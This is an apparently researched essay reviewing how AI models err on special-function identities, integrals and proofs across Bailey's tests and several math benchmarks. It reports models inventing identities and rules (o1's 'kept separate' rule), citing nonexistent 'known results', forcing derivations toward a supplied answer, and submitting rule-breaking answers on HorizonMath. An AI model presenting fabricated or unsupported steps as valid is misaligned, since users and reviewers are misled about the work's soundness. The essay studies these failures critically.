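The oddly written argument $a+b-a$ is just $b$. At $a=b=1/2$, Bailey found that the left side is $-7.0556$ and the right side is $-1.2751$. But at $a=b=1$ both sides equal exactly $\zeta(3)-\gamma\pi^2/6 \approx 0.2526$. This is a real example of the problem illustrated by the made-up formula for $KK'$, in which a false formula holds at the most convenient test point.

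ChatGPT's derivation had already failed by then, because an earlier line replaced $x^k$ with $(x^5)^k$. It ended with the expression

$$25+\gamma\psi'(\tfrac15)+\psi(\tfrac15)\psi'(\tfrac15)-\tfrac12\psi''(\tfrac65)$$

and claimed that dividing this by 25 gives "exactly" the requested formula. For that, the first term would have to be 125. As written, the result is $-3.92$, though every term of the series is positive.

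### A true formula with no support

Gemini 3 Pro needed only one formula for Problem 3:

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{H_k}{(k+a)^2} = (\gamma+\psi(a))\,\psi'(a)-\tfrac12\psi''(a).$$

This identity is correct. At $a=1/2$, $\gamma+\psi(a)=-2\ln2$, $\psi'(a)=\pi^2/2$ and $\psi''(a)=-14\zeta(3)$, so the right side is $7\zeta(3)-\pi^2\ln2$, the value that shows that DeepSeek's formula is wrong. Setting $a=1/5$, dividing by 25 and using $\psi''(1/5)=\psi''(6/5)-250$ gives Problem 3.

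But the model gave no proof, and when Bailey asked for a reference it supplied only a link to a software tool, so the claim is unsupported. The formula is also Problem 1 with $p=2$, so the model had assumed a more general version of what it was supposed to prove. A reader who can't test the formulas has no way to tell this "general identity" from DeepSeek's "known formula".

### The right answer after a wrong one

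Bailey then gave Gemini 3 Pro the general Problem 1. It started from what it called a generating function:

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{H_k}{k+t} = \tfrac12\Big[(\gamma+\psi(t))^2+\psi'(t)\Big]-\tfrac12\zeta(2).$$

The left side is infinite, because $H_k$ keeps growing and even $\sum 1/(k+t)$ diverges. If you ignore that and differentiate $p-1$ times, you get the formula that appeared later in the model's derivation:

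$$\frac{(-1)^p}{(p-1)!}\Big[-(\gamma+\psi(t))\,\psi^{(p-1)}(t)-\tfrac12\psi^{(p)}(t)-\tfrac12R_p(t)\Big].$$

Here $R_p(t)$ is the same sum as in Problem 1. At $t=1/2$ and $p=3$, Bailey found the whole expression to be over 94 times too high. The three terms in the bracket have sizes 23.32967, 48.70455 and 24.35227. Gemini 3 Pro's signs add them all together, giving

$$\tfrac12(23.32967+48.70455+24.35227) = 48.1932,$$

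whereas the true sum is

$$\tfrac12(-23.32967+48.70455-24.35227) = 0.5113.$$

The next line of the output applied a true recurrence that rewrites $\psi^{(p)}(t)$ in terms of $\psi^{(p)}(t+1)$, which affects only the middle term. Yet the final formula had the correct signs on the other two terms as well, and it is equivalent to Problem 1. No valid algebra leads from the second-last formula to the last.

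The model wasn't far from a real proof. Changing one sign in the generating function and subtracting $1/k$ to make the series converge gives a true statement,

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty H_k\Big(\frac1{k+t}-\frac1k\Big) = \tfrac12\Big[\psi'(t)-(\gamma+\psi(t))^2\Big]-\frac{\pi^2}{4},$$

and differentiating it gives Problem 1. It would still need a proof of its own.

The model may not have simply copied its last line from the prompt. The prompt, as Bailey prints it, leaves out the factor of 2 in the denominator, so the formula to be proved gives twice the correct value. Gemini 3 Pro's final formula includes the 2. Unless the omission is a misprint in Bailey's paper, the model either had memorized the correct formula or fixed the prompt's version in working that Bailey couldn't see.

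### Divergent sums and missing steps

GPT-5.1 began well, by writing each $H_k$ as the convergent series $\sum_{n\ge0}\big(\frac1{n+1}-\frac1{n+k+1}\big)$. It then wrote several equations between divergent sums, such as

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac1{k+a} = \sum_{k=0}^\infty\frac1{k+a+1}.$$

This may look like harmless relabelling, but a derivation that treats such sums as numbers can reach almost any result. For example, subtract the harmonic series $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$ from itself. Pairing the terms one to one gives 0. Using two terms of the first copy for each term of the second gives

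$$\sum_{j=1}^\infty\Big(\frac1{2j-1}+\frac1{2j}-\frac1j\Big) = \ln2.$$

GPT-5.1 also got a sign wrong in its formula for $\sum 1/((5k+1)(k+a))$. At $a=1$ the formula gives $-0.178$, even though the terms of this sum are again all positive.

DeepSeek did something similar with an integral. It split off $\int_0^1 dx/(1-x)$ and wrote that this diverges but that the infinity cancels against another term. The original integral is finite because of such a cancellation, so it should not be split into parts that diverge separately.

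Claude Opus 4.5 made the cleanest start. It correctly reduced Problem 3 to

$$\frac1{25}\int_0^1\frac{\psi'(\frac65)-t\,\Phi(t,2,\frac65)}{1-t}\,dt, \qquad \Phi(t,2,a)=\sum_{n=0}^\infty\frac{t^n}{(n+a)^2}.$$

To evaluate this, it used the approximation

$$\Phi(t,2,a) = \psi'(a)+(t-1)\Big[\gamma\psi'(a)+\psi(a)-\tfrac12\psi''(a)\Big]+O((t-1)^2)$$

near $t=1$, and then it simply stated the requested answer. Bailey calls the approximation "enigmatic" and objects to the lack of detail. In fact it is false. The slope of $\Phi$ at $t=1$ would have to be $\sum n/(n+a)^2$, which is infinite, so no finite coefficient can be right. At $a=1$ the bracket equals 1.57, while the average slope of $\Phi$ is 4.03 from $t=0.99$ to 1 and 6.27 from $t=0.999$ to 1. Even a correct approximation near $t=1$ wouldn't determine an integral that starts at 0.

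Some of the unsupported steps were valid. Several models wrote $H_k$ as $\int_0^1(1-x^k)/(1-x)\,dx$ and moved the integral outside the sum. ChatGPT's justification was "absolute convergence holds", Claude briefly mentioned the relevant theorem, and Gemini gave no reason. The swap is valid because nothing in the expression is negative, and one sentence would have been enough to justify it.

### How much weight Bailey's tests can bear

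Seven outputs, six of them on the same problem, are far too few to estimate an error rate. Bailey reports a single run of each prompt, and he used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 through a third-party site, so it isn't clear how those models were set up or how long they could reason. The prompts also contained the target formula, so a model could end with the correct formula whatever errors it made in the derivation. A model that has to find the formula itself might behave differently. Because the formula was supplied, grading only the final answers would have been uninformative here.

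The results are also old for such a fast-moving field. On Bailey's blog, Math Scholar, *How effective are current AI models on mathematical research problems?* describes ChatGPT's 2023 attempts at four classical theorems as "abysmal", but rates DeepSeek's 2025 attempts at three of the same four as rather good. By August 2026, the blog's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* was calling the past year's progress "rather stunning", while passing on other mathematicians' concern about plausible but incorrect proofs.

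I would not use Bailey's study to predict how a model from December 2026 will handle Problem 3. Its lasting value is its worked examples, which show what an invented identity looks like inside a derivation that looks competent.

### Physics models that made up rules

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported the same pattern in physics a year earlier, in February 2025. The models it tested are now outdated, but its examples show clearly how a known answer can distort a derivation.

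In one problem GPT-4o needed the imaginary part of a quantity $k$, but it had arrived at $k=\sqrt{\omega\sigma}$, which is real. It wrote

$$\sqrt{\omega\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\omega\sigma}\,\Big(\frac1{\sqrt2}+\frac{i}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

With $\omega\sigma=1$, this would make 1 approximately equal to $0.707+0.707i$. The right side is the correct value of $\sqrt{i\omega\sigma}$, so the model had probably dropped a factor of $i$ earlier and put it back where it was needed.

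The second example comes from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its calculation contained the product $(1+\gamma_5)(1-\gamma_5)$, where $\gamma_5$ is a matrix whose square is the identity. The product is therefore zero, as o1 wrote, and so is the whole expression. But o1 had assumed the answer was nonzero, so it wrote that the two factors "need to be kept separate" to stop the expression from vanishing. No such rule exists, because the product is $1-\gamma_5^2=0$ however the terms are arranged. In one of several attempts, o1 still got the correct final answer, which the researchers think it guessed or recalled.

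TPBench also contains a false value that a numerical test could have missed. The problem was to approximate an integral $I(b)$ by a cubic polynomial in $b$, with at least 90% accuracy for $b$ between 0 and 1. Both o1 and o3-mini, a later reasoning model, misapplied a series expansion by expanding the integrand in powers of $x$ around $x=0$, where the series has radius of convergence zero, and using the result up to $x=1$. On some attempts o3-mini also gave $I(0)=\pi/2$, and it could not produce a coherent proof when the researchers pressed it. The true value is 1.65221, so $\pi/2\approx1.5708$ is wrong by about 5% and would have passed a check with a 10% tolerance. The experts' own polynomial gives 1.54633, which is further off.

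Other errors came from memory. QwQ, an experimental model from the Qwen team, cited "standard tables or textbooks" and gave two coefficients from quantum mechanics as $\sqrt{2/3}$ and $\sqrt{1/3}$. The correct values are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. On a problem about supersymmetry, all the advanced models recalled the textbook result and missed a minus sign that came from the question's conventions.

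### GPT-5 and a false identity in probability

*Mathematical research with GPT-5* (Diez, da Maia and Nourdin, September 2025) records the work of three probabilists at the University of Luxembourg with GPT-5 and includes the transcripts. They worked on a topic they know very well, the Malliavin–Stein method, which measures how far a random quantity is from having a normal distribution.

The random quantities here are multiple Wiener–Itô integrals, each with an order $p$ and a kernel $u$, a function of $p$ variables. A standard normal variable $N$ is a simple example of order 1, and $N^2-1$ is one of order 2. An existing theorem shows that a sum $Y+Z$ of two such integrals, one of odd order and one of even order, approaches a normal distribution if its variance is 1 and its fourth moment approaches 3. The researchers asked GPT-5 for a version that gives the rate of convergence.

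GPT-5 chose the right tools and gave a broadly correct statement, but its formula for the covariance of $Y^2$ and $Z^2$ was wrong. When the researchers asked it to check the formula, it gave a fresh derivation of the same formula, which relied on the identity

$$(p+q)!\,\|u\,\widetilde\otimes\,v\|^2 = p!\,q!\,\|u\|^2\|v\|^2.$$

The symbol $\widetilde\otimes$ means a product averaged over all orderings of the variables. The identity is false even for $p=q=1$, where the left side is $\|u\|^2\|v\|^2+\langle u,v\rangle^2$. If $u$ and $v$ are the same unit vector, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. For $Y=N$ and $Z=N^2-1$, GPT-5's formula also gives half the true covariance, 4 instead of 8.

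A general request to check the work had failed. GPT-5 acknowledged the error only when the researchers, who already knew which line was wrong, named the identity and asked why it should hold. It then produced the $p=q=1$ counterexample and the correct formula.

Diez and colleagues say that the error could have invalidated the whole proof. By luck, the main inequality still holds, even though GPT-5 derived it from a false identity. That step requires the covariance to be at least as large as the expression GPT-5 wrote down, and the correct formula adds only terms that are zero or positive.

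Expert checking is the best standard available for this kind of work, but it can miss errors, and the finished paper seems to contain a small one. Its last step bounds a variance by $\frac32\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the fourth moment minus 3. The inequalities it combines give only $2\kappa$, because they include a term $12C$, where $C$ is the covariance, while $\kappa$ contains only $6C$. The theorem is still true, because the odd-order and even-order parts of the expression are uncorrelated, which gives a bound of $\frac23\kappa$.

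In a second session the researchers asked for a similar theorem about Poisson noise, which comes in discrete jumps. This time GPT-5 missed a true result, that the covariance of the squares is never negative. Knowing this would have let it drop its theorem's assumption that the covariance tends to zero. When the researchers asked whether a paper they had supplied contained anything to show the result, GPT-5 replied "Short answer: no". They then pointed to inequality (2.4) in the same paper, and GPT-5 derived the result at once.

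The researchers compare GPT-5 to a junior assistant. They had hoped it would save time, but verifying everything and steering the corrections slowed them down.

### Newer models

There are still few expert checks of models from the second half of 2026. The closest to Bailey's is the Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026 and also supplied formulas for people to prove with AI. The Ramanujan Machine Group (2026) explains in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* that it had to choose complicated formulas because AI "can immediately prove most simple forms". Bailey's Problem 3 might well count as simple by that standard.

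*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports expert verdicts on 137 written proofs for eight questions whose proofs were known but unpublished. The challenge also included two open conjectures. Reviewers judged 54 of the 137 proofs correct (39%) and 30 partial, and found major issues in the other 53 (39%). A correct proof could leave a step unproved only if it followed simply from standard methods in the field.

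Question 4 is the most similar to Bailey's problems. It is a double sum containing squares of harmonic numbers, and its closed form involves $\mathrm{Li}_4(1/2)$, $\zeta(3)$ and powers of $\ln2$. Of its 19 proofs, 4 were correct, 7 were partial and 8 had major issues. For the other seven questions, 50 of 118 proofs were correct.

These figures show that, by the summer of 2026, a polished AI-assisted proof of a true formula was still more likely than not to have an error or a gap, at least on problems this hard. They do not measure how often models invent identities, because "major issues" covers every kind of serious failure and Sorani and colleagues don't count false formulas separately. Participants also chose their own tools and decided what to submit, many did not report which models they had used, and one person reviewed each part of a submission. Progress was nonetheless quick. When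 the group posted the challenge, the leading models could not solve any of the questions from a single prompt, yet every question ended up with at least two correct proofs.

A proof from September 2026 held up better. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* is a number theory paper built on an argument by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its author asked the model to improve a bound in a theorem by Paul Erdős and three co-authors, and the model produced both the improved statement and a proof. The author checked the proof line by line and verified the outside results it used. The central idea survived, though the author filled in details where the proof was compressed or incomplete. The author also discarded false starts and claims from the session that the final proof did not need. People rarely write papers about proofs that fail, so we can't tell from this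 one success how often Fable 5.1 gets such things right.

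## How often do models get integrals and special-function problems wrong?

Benchmarks that score only the final answer can cover thousands of problems, far more than experts could check line by line. On the two largest such benchmarks on calculus and special functions, the best models of 2025 got about a fifth of the problems wrong on one and failed about half on the other, even with three attempts at each problem. Nobody seems to have published scores on either benchmark for the best models of December 2026, which would probably do much better. The scores don't show how many errors came from a false formula.

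### ASyMOB: 100 problems and their variants

The largest test is *ASyMOB*, from the Technion in Israel. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) generated its 35,368 problems from 100 originals, which they call seeds. None of the seeds are word problems. Thirty are integrals, 23 are differential equations, 22 are series, 15 are limits, and 10 involve hypergeometric functions. The team wrote 45 of the seeds and took the other 55 from university-level benchmarks and olympiads.

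One seed is the limit

$$\lim_{x\to0}\left(\frac{2\tan(x/2)}{x}\right)^{3/x^2} = e^{1/4}.$$

For small $x$, the expression in the brackets is about $1+x^2/12$, and raising that to the power $3/x^2$ gives $e^{3/12}$ in the limit. The team makes variants of a seed through small changes, called perturbations, that leave the required method the same:

- A symbolic perturbation adds letters. With three of them, the problem becomes $\lim_{x\to0} A\left(\frac{2\tan(Bx/2)}{Bx}\right)^{3C/(Bx)^2}$, and the answer is $Ae^{C/4}$.
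- A numeric perturbation puts numbers in place of the letters. With $A=17$, $B=91$ and $C=57$, the answer is $17e^{57/4}$.
- An equivalence perturbation inserts complicated expressions that equal 1, such as $\sin^2(-Ax)+\cos^2(Ax)$, so the answer is still $e^{1/4}$.

The models could simplify each of the inserted expressions when they met it alone. (The paper lists all ten as identical to 1 for any values of their variables, but the logarithmic ones are undefined when one variable equals 1. It is easy to drop a condition.)

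To score a response, a program extracts the final formula, translates it into SymPy's notation, and tests it in two ways. The symbolic test subtracts the reference answer and uses SymPy to simplify the difference. The formula passes this test if the result is zero, or a constant for an indefinite integral. The numerical test replaces every letter with a random number and compares the formula's value with the reference answer's, five times, with a tolerance of 0.002%.

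An answer needs to pass only one of the two tests, because SymPy often fails to recognise that two forms of an answer are equal. For one seed, the reference answer is $\frac12\sqrt x$, while Mathematica returns the equivalent $e^{\frac12(\ln x-2\ln2)}$.

This seems a sound way to judge a final formula, because a false formula that works at one special value, like the one with $\Gamma(1/4)$ above, would almost certainly fail at five random points. The published rates exclude about 6% of the extracted answers, which the program could not translate or test.

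### Scores on ASyMOB

The team tested 13 models, none newer than 2025. Five of them ran both with and without code, making 18 setups. On average, a setup solved 74.6% of the seeds but only 46.8% of the full benchmark. The table gives scores in percent for six of the models and for SymPy alone. All columns except the last are for models without code.

| | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence | All | All, with code |
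|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 | not tested |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 | |

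The average of 46.8% depends heavily on which models Shalyt and colleagues included, and several were small or old. The three strongest each got about 22% of the problems wrong. Their totals are too close to rank, because a model tends to get variants of the same seed problem right or wrong together. Allowing for that, the team puts the 95% intervals at roughly 2.4 points.

The 22% error rate probably overstates how often these models get an ordinary integral wrong. On the seeds, which look like ordinary problems, the same three models missed only 5 or 6 in 100. About 55% of the benchmark consists of equivalence variants, which are deliberately messy to imitate the expressions that appear midway through a long derivation. Few people would set one as a question.

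The equivalence scores may also overstate the models' ability. These variants have the same answer as their seed, so a model that recognises the seed can answer $e^{1/4}$ without simplifying anything. This might help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on equivalence variants than on symbolic ones, where the answer changes.

Models did worse on integrals than on special functions. Averaged over all setups, the success rate was 59.5% on limits, 46.8% on series, 46.4% on hypergeometric functions, 45.6% on differential equations and 42.6% on integrals. Without code, the three strongest models scored between 79.5% and 83.1% on the hypergeometric problems, about ten points higher than on integrals. But all 3,018 hypergeometric problems come from ten seeds, so a different ten could have given a different result.

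Small changes to a problem may lower success rates so much because models have memorised answers. Shalyt and colleagues favour this explanation, and one of their variants supports it. The variant replaces every added letter with 1, which makes the problem mathematically identical to the seed and lengthens some expressions by only 3 or 4%. In some cases, this still cut the success rate by half or more.

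They also put the seed problem and its answer into the prompt to see how much this helped. On the variants with only 1s, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 2 points, GPT-4o gained 27 and a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family gained 43.5. On more heavily changed variants, the gains were only 2, 5.1 and 6.8 points. Knowing the original answer is therefore not much help on heavily changed problems, and a model that relied on memory would struggle with them.

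The paper presents its results as support for an earlier claim that language models cannot do "genuine logical reasoning", but the results don't show this. In the paper's own table, the three strongest models kept over 80% of their seed performance on the full benchmark, and the paper describes their robustness as a possible "regime shift". Models have since proved famous conjectures, which would be hard to do from memory.

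### What code added

SymPy alone solved 39.2% of the benchmark. Its perfect score on the seeds means little, because the team had used computer algebra to validate the seeds when choosing them. It scored lowest on equivalence, at 21.9%. It could not reduce two of the five harder expressions to 1, although language models solved many of the problems that contained them.

Code helped weak models most. GPT-4o's total rose from 16.8% to 35.3%, and its score on one set of numeric variants rose by 37.7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about 3 points. The stronger models gained nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9 points.

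The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the model to use Python instead of letting it decide when a program would help. Shalyt and colleagues add that a simple call to SymPy usually can't solve the problems that strong models still fail. Strong models can still benefit from code, as Claude Opus 5 did when it ran and revised programs in the engineering tests by Hamdi and colleagues.

On one integral in ASyMOB, GPT-4o considered a correct substitution but still got the answer wrong, and the standard computer algebra systems could not solve the integral as written. When the researchers told GPT-4o to make the substitution first and then hand over the simpler integral, Mathematica solved it. The paper doesn't measure how often combining a model with a computer algebra system in this way works.

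### IntegralBench: harder integrals, lower scores

IntegralBench contains 317 definite integrals, which Tang and colleagues took from Brychkov's handbook and three series of integration competitions. In July 2025 they reported results for nine models, each with three attempts per problem. The prompt asked for an exact formula and its value to ten decimal places. The table shows five of the nine models.

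| | pass@3, numerical | all@3, numerical | pass@3, symbolic | all@3, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50.16% | 28.71% | 56.15% | 38.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.43% | 29.97% | 53.63% | 37.85% |
| Doubao 1.5 thinking pro | 45.43% | 30.60% | 52.37% | 40.38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.81% | 18.93% | 47.00% | 26.81% |
| Claude 3.7 | 24.61% | 14.51% | 29.97% | 16.72% |

Alibaba's Qwen3 had the best pass@3 scores, but on half the problems none of its three attempts gave the right decimal. It was right all three times (all@3) on only 28.71%. Even the most consistent model, ByteDance's Doubao, had all@3 scores of only 30.60% and 40.38%.

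Human experts rated the difficulty of each integral from 1 to 5. The models were close to perfect on levels 1 and 2 but often close to zero on the hardest integrals. The overall score therefore depends on how many hard integrals the benchmark contains, and the same models would score much higher on a typical calculus exam.

The newest results on integrals like these come from the conference slides *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026). The team tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 on about 1,500 hard integrals, some of them from IntegralBench and ASyMOB. They describe frontier models as strong on the first attempt, and adding a computer algebra check led to more correct answers.

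IntegralBench's numerical score also penalises bad arithmetic. In one of its examples, a model correctly derived

$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{x\arcsin(x/2)}{\sqrt{1/4-x^2}}\,dx = \frac18\Big(16E(\tfrac14)-15K(\tfrac14)\Big) \approx 0.0990,$$

where $1/4$ is the modulus. It then used 1.5308 for $E(\frac14)$ instead of 1.5460, and so gave 0.0686 as the value of the integral. An error of 1% in $E$ had become an error of 31%, because $16E$ and $15K$ nearly cancel. Every formula in the derivation was true, yet the numerical answer was wrong.

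### Does the symbolic score measure correct formulas?

The symbolic score is supposed to handle cases like this one by judging the formula separately. According to the paper, DeepSeek writes a program to evaluate the model's formula, and the formula counts as correct if the result is within $10^{-6}$ of the decimal the same model supplied, regardless of the integral's true value.

This kind of check tests only whether the model's formula matches the model's own decimal. A model that answers $\pi$ and gives 3.1415926536 passes whatever the integral is. The correct formula with $E$ and $K$ above would fail, because it doesn't match the model's wrong decimal.

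But the paper also says that the most common failure was a correct formula with a wrong decimal, and it cites the higher symbolic scores as evidence. Those scores support the claim only if the program compared formulas with the true value.

GPT-4.1's pass@3 scores correspond to 149 problems solved symbolically and 85 solved numerically. So on at least 64 problems, the check accepted a formula although all three of the model's decimals were wrong. If the check compares formulas with the model's own decimals, as the paper describes, those formulas are wrong too. If it compares them with the true value, the formulas are correct and GPT-4.1 made only arithmetic errors.

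The second reading seems more likely to me, since a model without a calculator will often fail to get ten decimal places right. But until someone confirms this from the code, the 56.15% is not a reliable estimate of how often Qwen3 finds a correct closed form. The numerical scores don't have this problem.

### A false elliptic formula filed as a formatting error

In IntegralBench's appendix, one model cites a "known result for the product of two complete elliptic integrals" that sets $K(k)K(k')$ equal to a constant. This closely resembles $K(k)K(k')=\pi^2/4$, the formula made up above to illustrate an invented identity. The earlier table of $KK'$ shows that the product is not constant.

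The model then says that this identity doesn't directly help, and cites a second "known result" which gives the whole integral as $\pi^4/16\approx6.088$. The integral seems to be

$$\int_0^1 K(\sqrt x)\,K(\sqrt{1-x})\,dx = \frac{\pi^3}{8} \approx 3.876,$$

where $\sqrt x$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$ are moduli. If so, the second formula is false too. The same table shows that 6.088 is too large. The product is 5.82 at $k=0.1$, which corresponds to $x=0.01$, and it stays below that until $x=0.99$. Its average over the whole interval can hardly be above 6.

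The two "known results" also contradict each other. With $k=\sqrt x$, the integrand is $K(k)K(k')$. If that product were constant, the integral from 0 to 1 would equal the same constant, so there would be no need to look up its value.

Tang and colleagues present this output as an example of a format violation, because the model wrapped its answer in the wrong markup. They say it "correctly computes the symbolic answer", but they also call the mathematics "possibly correct". With the right markup, $\pi^4/16$ would have passed the symbolic check as the paper describes it, because the model's decimal, 6.0880681896, agrees with its formula.

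Another of their examples has a similar problem. A model gave 1.7724538509 for an integral containing a Bessel function and said that it had no simple closed form. The paper calls this decimal accurate and faults the model only for refusing to give a formula. But the integral appears to be

$$\int_0^2 x^{-1/4}(2-x)^{-3/4}\,I_{1/2}\!\left(\sqrt[4]{x(2-x)}\right)dx = \sqrt2\,\pi\,I_{1/4}(\tfrac12)^2 \approx 2.985,$$

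where $I_\nu$ is the modified Bessel function. The model's number is $\sqrt\pi$ to ten decimal places, so it probably came from a mistaken formula and not from numerical integration.

These are only two of more than 8,500 outputs, but they show that the paper's categories describe what a response looked like and that responses in any category can contain mathematical errors.

### HARDMath2: applied mathematics

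Exact answers are rare in much of applied mathematics, so people look for approximate formulas. *HARDMath2*, a 2025 benchmark by Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, contains 211 problems of this kind from a Harvard graduate course. Students wrote many of them and had to find ones that Gemini 2.0 Flash got wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

A program scores each answer by giving every variable a random value between 1 and 2 and comparing the model's formula with the students' formula at that point. It skips the few answers it can't parse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking had the highest overall score, 60.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 57.7% and o3 with 52.5%, while GPT-4o scored 4.2%.

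Integrals were the easiest category in HARDMath2 for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini both scored 78.6% on them, and even Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 16.7% overall, reached 76.9%. In ASyMOB, by contrast, integrals were the hardest topic. But HARDMath2 seems to have very few integrals. The scores match 11 out of 14 and 10 out of 13, so a single problem moves a score by about 7 points.

An error in one problem shows how little the score reveals about the cause. The students disguised a well-known equation for a spreading population by adding a drift term:

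$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}-\frac{10}{\sqrt{30}}\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac25\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}+2u(1-u).$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for a wave that moves at speed $c$ without changing shape. It set $c=-10/\sqrt{30}$ to simplify the equation by removing a term. But the wave shape it then proposed, $(1+e^{a(x-ct)})^{-2}$ with $a>0$, satisfies the equation only if $c=0$. The model used a simplification when the condition that would justify it didn't hold, which is close to misapplying a result. The benchmark counts this as one wrong answer, the same as a lost minus sign.

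Roggeveen and colleagues also had a language model grade whole solutions for partial credit, using the rubrics from the students' oral exams. On nonlinear partial differential equations, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.3% with partial credit but 44.3% on final answers alone, and o4-mini scored 60.9% and 23.1%. If the model graded accurately, many of the wrong answers must have followed a good deal of correct work.

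### A new closed form for an elliptic integral

The benchmarks discussed so far use problems with known answers. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes HorizonMath, a benchmark first released in March 2026 that mostly uses problems nobody had solved. Many of its 113 problems require finding a closed form for a constant given as an integral or a series.

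One such constant comes from a calculation in physics:

$$I_0 = \frac{4\sqrt2}{\pi}\int_0^1\frac{1+\sqrt z}{(1+z)^3}\Big(2E(z)-(1-z)K(z)\Big)dz \approx 1.77425.$$

Here $K$ and $E$ take the parameter $m=k^2$, as the problem states explicitly. GPT-5.4 Pro found

$$I_0 = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt\pi}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

This is $2E-\frac12K$ at the modulus $k=1/\sqrt2$. With the values given earlier, $2\times1.350644-\frac12\times1.854075=1.77425$.

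A program compares each proposed formula with an accurate numerical value and normally requires 20 matching digits. The prompt shows at most five significant figures. A model could search for a formula that fits those five, but a false one would be very unlikely to match the next 15. Wang and colleagues rightly say that a match is only strong evidence, not a proof. The formula for $I_0$ has more support because it matches to 140 digits and their appendix outlines a derivation. The derivation begins with Landen's transformation, a genuine identity that relates elliptic integrals at two different moduli.

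Checking only numerical agreement would badly overstate the scores. A second check uses a language model to look for forbidden methods, such as returning the integral itself or computing it numerically. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, submitted 50 answers that had the right value but broke these rules, compared with 10 accepted solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro had 43 such rule-breaking answers.

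GPT-5.6 Sol at its Max setting has the best score, solving 13 of 113 problems (11.5%), including six that were unsolved when the benchmark was made. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, reported that most models scored near 0% and that GPT-5.4 Pro found three new solutions.

The 11.5% figure does not imply an error rate of 88.5%, because some of these constants may have no closed form of the permitted kind, and human experts had not found one for any of the unsolved cases. The ten problems with known solutions are a better guide to error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved seven, GPT-5.4 Pro five, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro three each. Ten problems are too few for a precise rate, but they show that strong models from the first half of 2026 could still miss known results.

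### What final-answer scores leave unmeasured

Suppose a model gets 78% of its answers right, about the best result on ASyMOB. How often did it use an invented identity? The score is compatible with very different answers. If half of the wrong solutions and a tenth of the right ones contain an invented identity, the overall rate is

$$0.22\times0.5+0.78\times0.1 = 0.188,$$

or about 19%. If only a twentieth of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones contain one, the rate is about 1%. Those fractions are made up, but nothing in the published scores rules out either case.

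The wrong answers are hard to interpret because they have so many causes. IntegralBench lists five kinds of failure: running out of space, repeating the same line forever, using the wrong format, declining to give a formula, and giving a decimal that doesn't match the formula. It doesn't say how many failures belong to each kind. It also has no category for invented identities, so the false product formula for $K$ and $K'$ was classed as a formatting failure.

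Models can also reach correct answers through invalid steps, and even ASyMOB's careful scoring would accept a derivation like Gemini 3 Pro's in Bailey's test. Perturbing the problem makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answer, but it doesn't show whether the steps are valid.

Reading the whole solution can catch more errors, but graders still miss some. While collecting seed problems, Shalyt and colleagues found an answer in an older benchmark that had received 5 out of 5 despite integrating $x^7$ as $\frac17x^8$ instead of $\frac18x^8$. A grader who misses that could easily miss a false identity for a special function.

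Measuring how often models invent identities would require checking each formula they use without deriving it, across a large sample of solutions that includes ones with correct answers. No benchmark seems to have done this for calculus or special functions, so there is no published rate, even for older models.

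## How often do written proofs rest on results that do not exist or do not apply?

Benchmarks that grade proofs come closer to answering this question than those that score only final answers. The most informative is First Proof, the research-level benchmark. In its second batch, from June 2026, 22 of 39 AI-written proofs failed. Going by the editors' summaries, 9 of those 22 relied for their decisive step on a result from the literature, but the source did not contain the result, did not apply, or did not cover what the proof needed. First Proof doesn't publish this count, and another reader might get a count one or two higher or lower. The other studies cover either more proofs with cruder grading or far fewer proofs.

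### A language model grades 2,000 proofs

In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models one attempt at each of 200 proof problems. The set has 52 problems at junior high school level, 88 at senior high school level and 60 at undergraduate level, and covers nine subjects, including calculus. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every proof and labelled any errors in it, using ten error types and "others".

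The most relevant type is "hidden assumption", which means applying a theorem or operation without establishing its hypotheses. The paper's two examples are differentiating a function known only to be continuous and swapping a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence. This type is almost the same as a misapplied result in the sense used above.

The second example is a bit too strict, because uniform convergence is sufficient for the swap but not necessary. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions $x^n$ do not converge uniformly, yet

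$$\int_0^1 x^n\,dx = \frac{1}{n+1} \to 0,$$

which is the integral of the limit. A proof could justify this swap by another theorem, and a judge that took the example literally would still mark it wrong.

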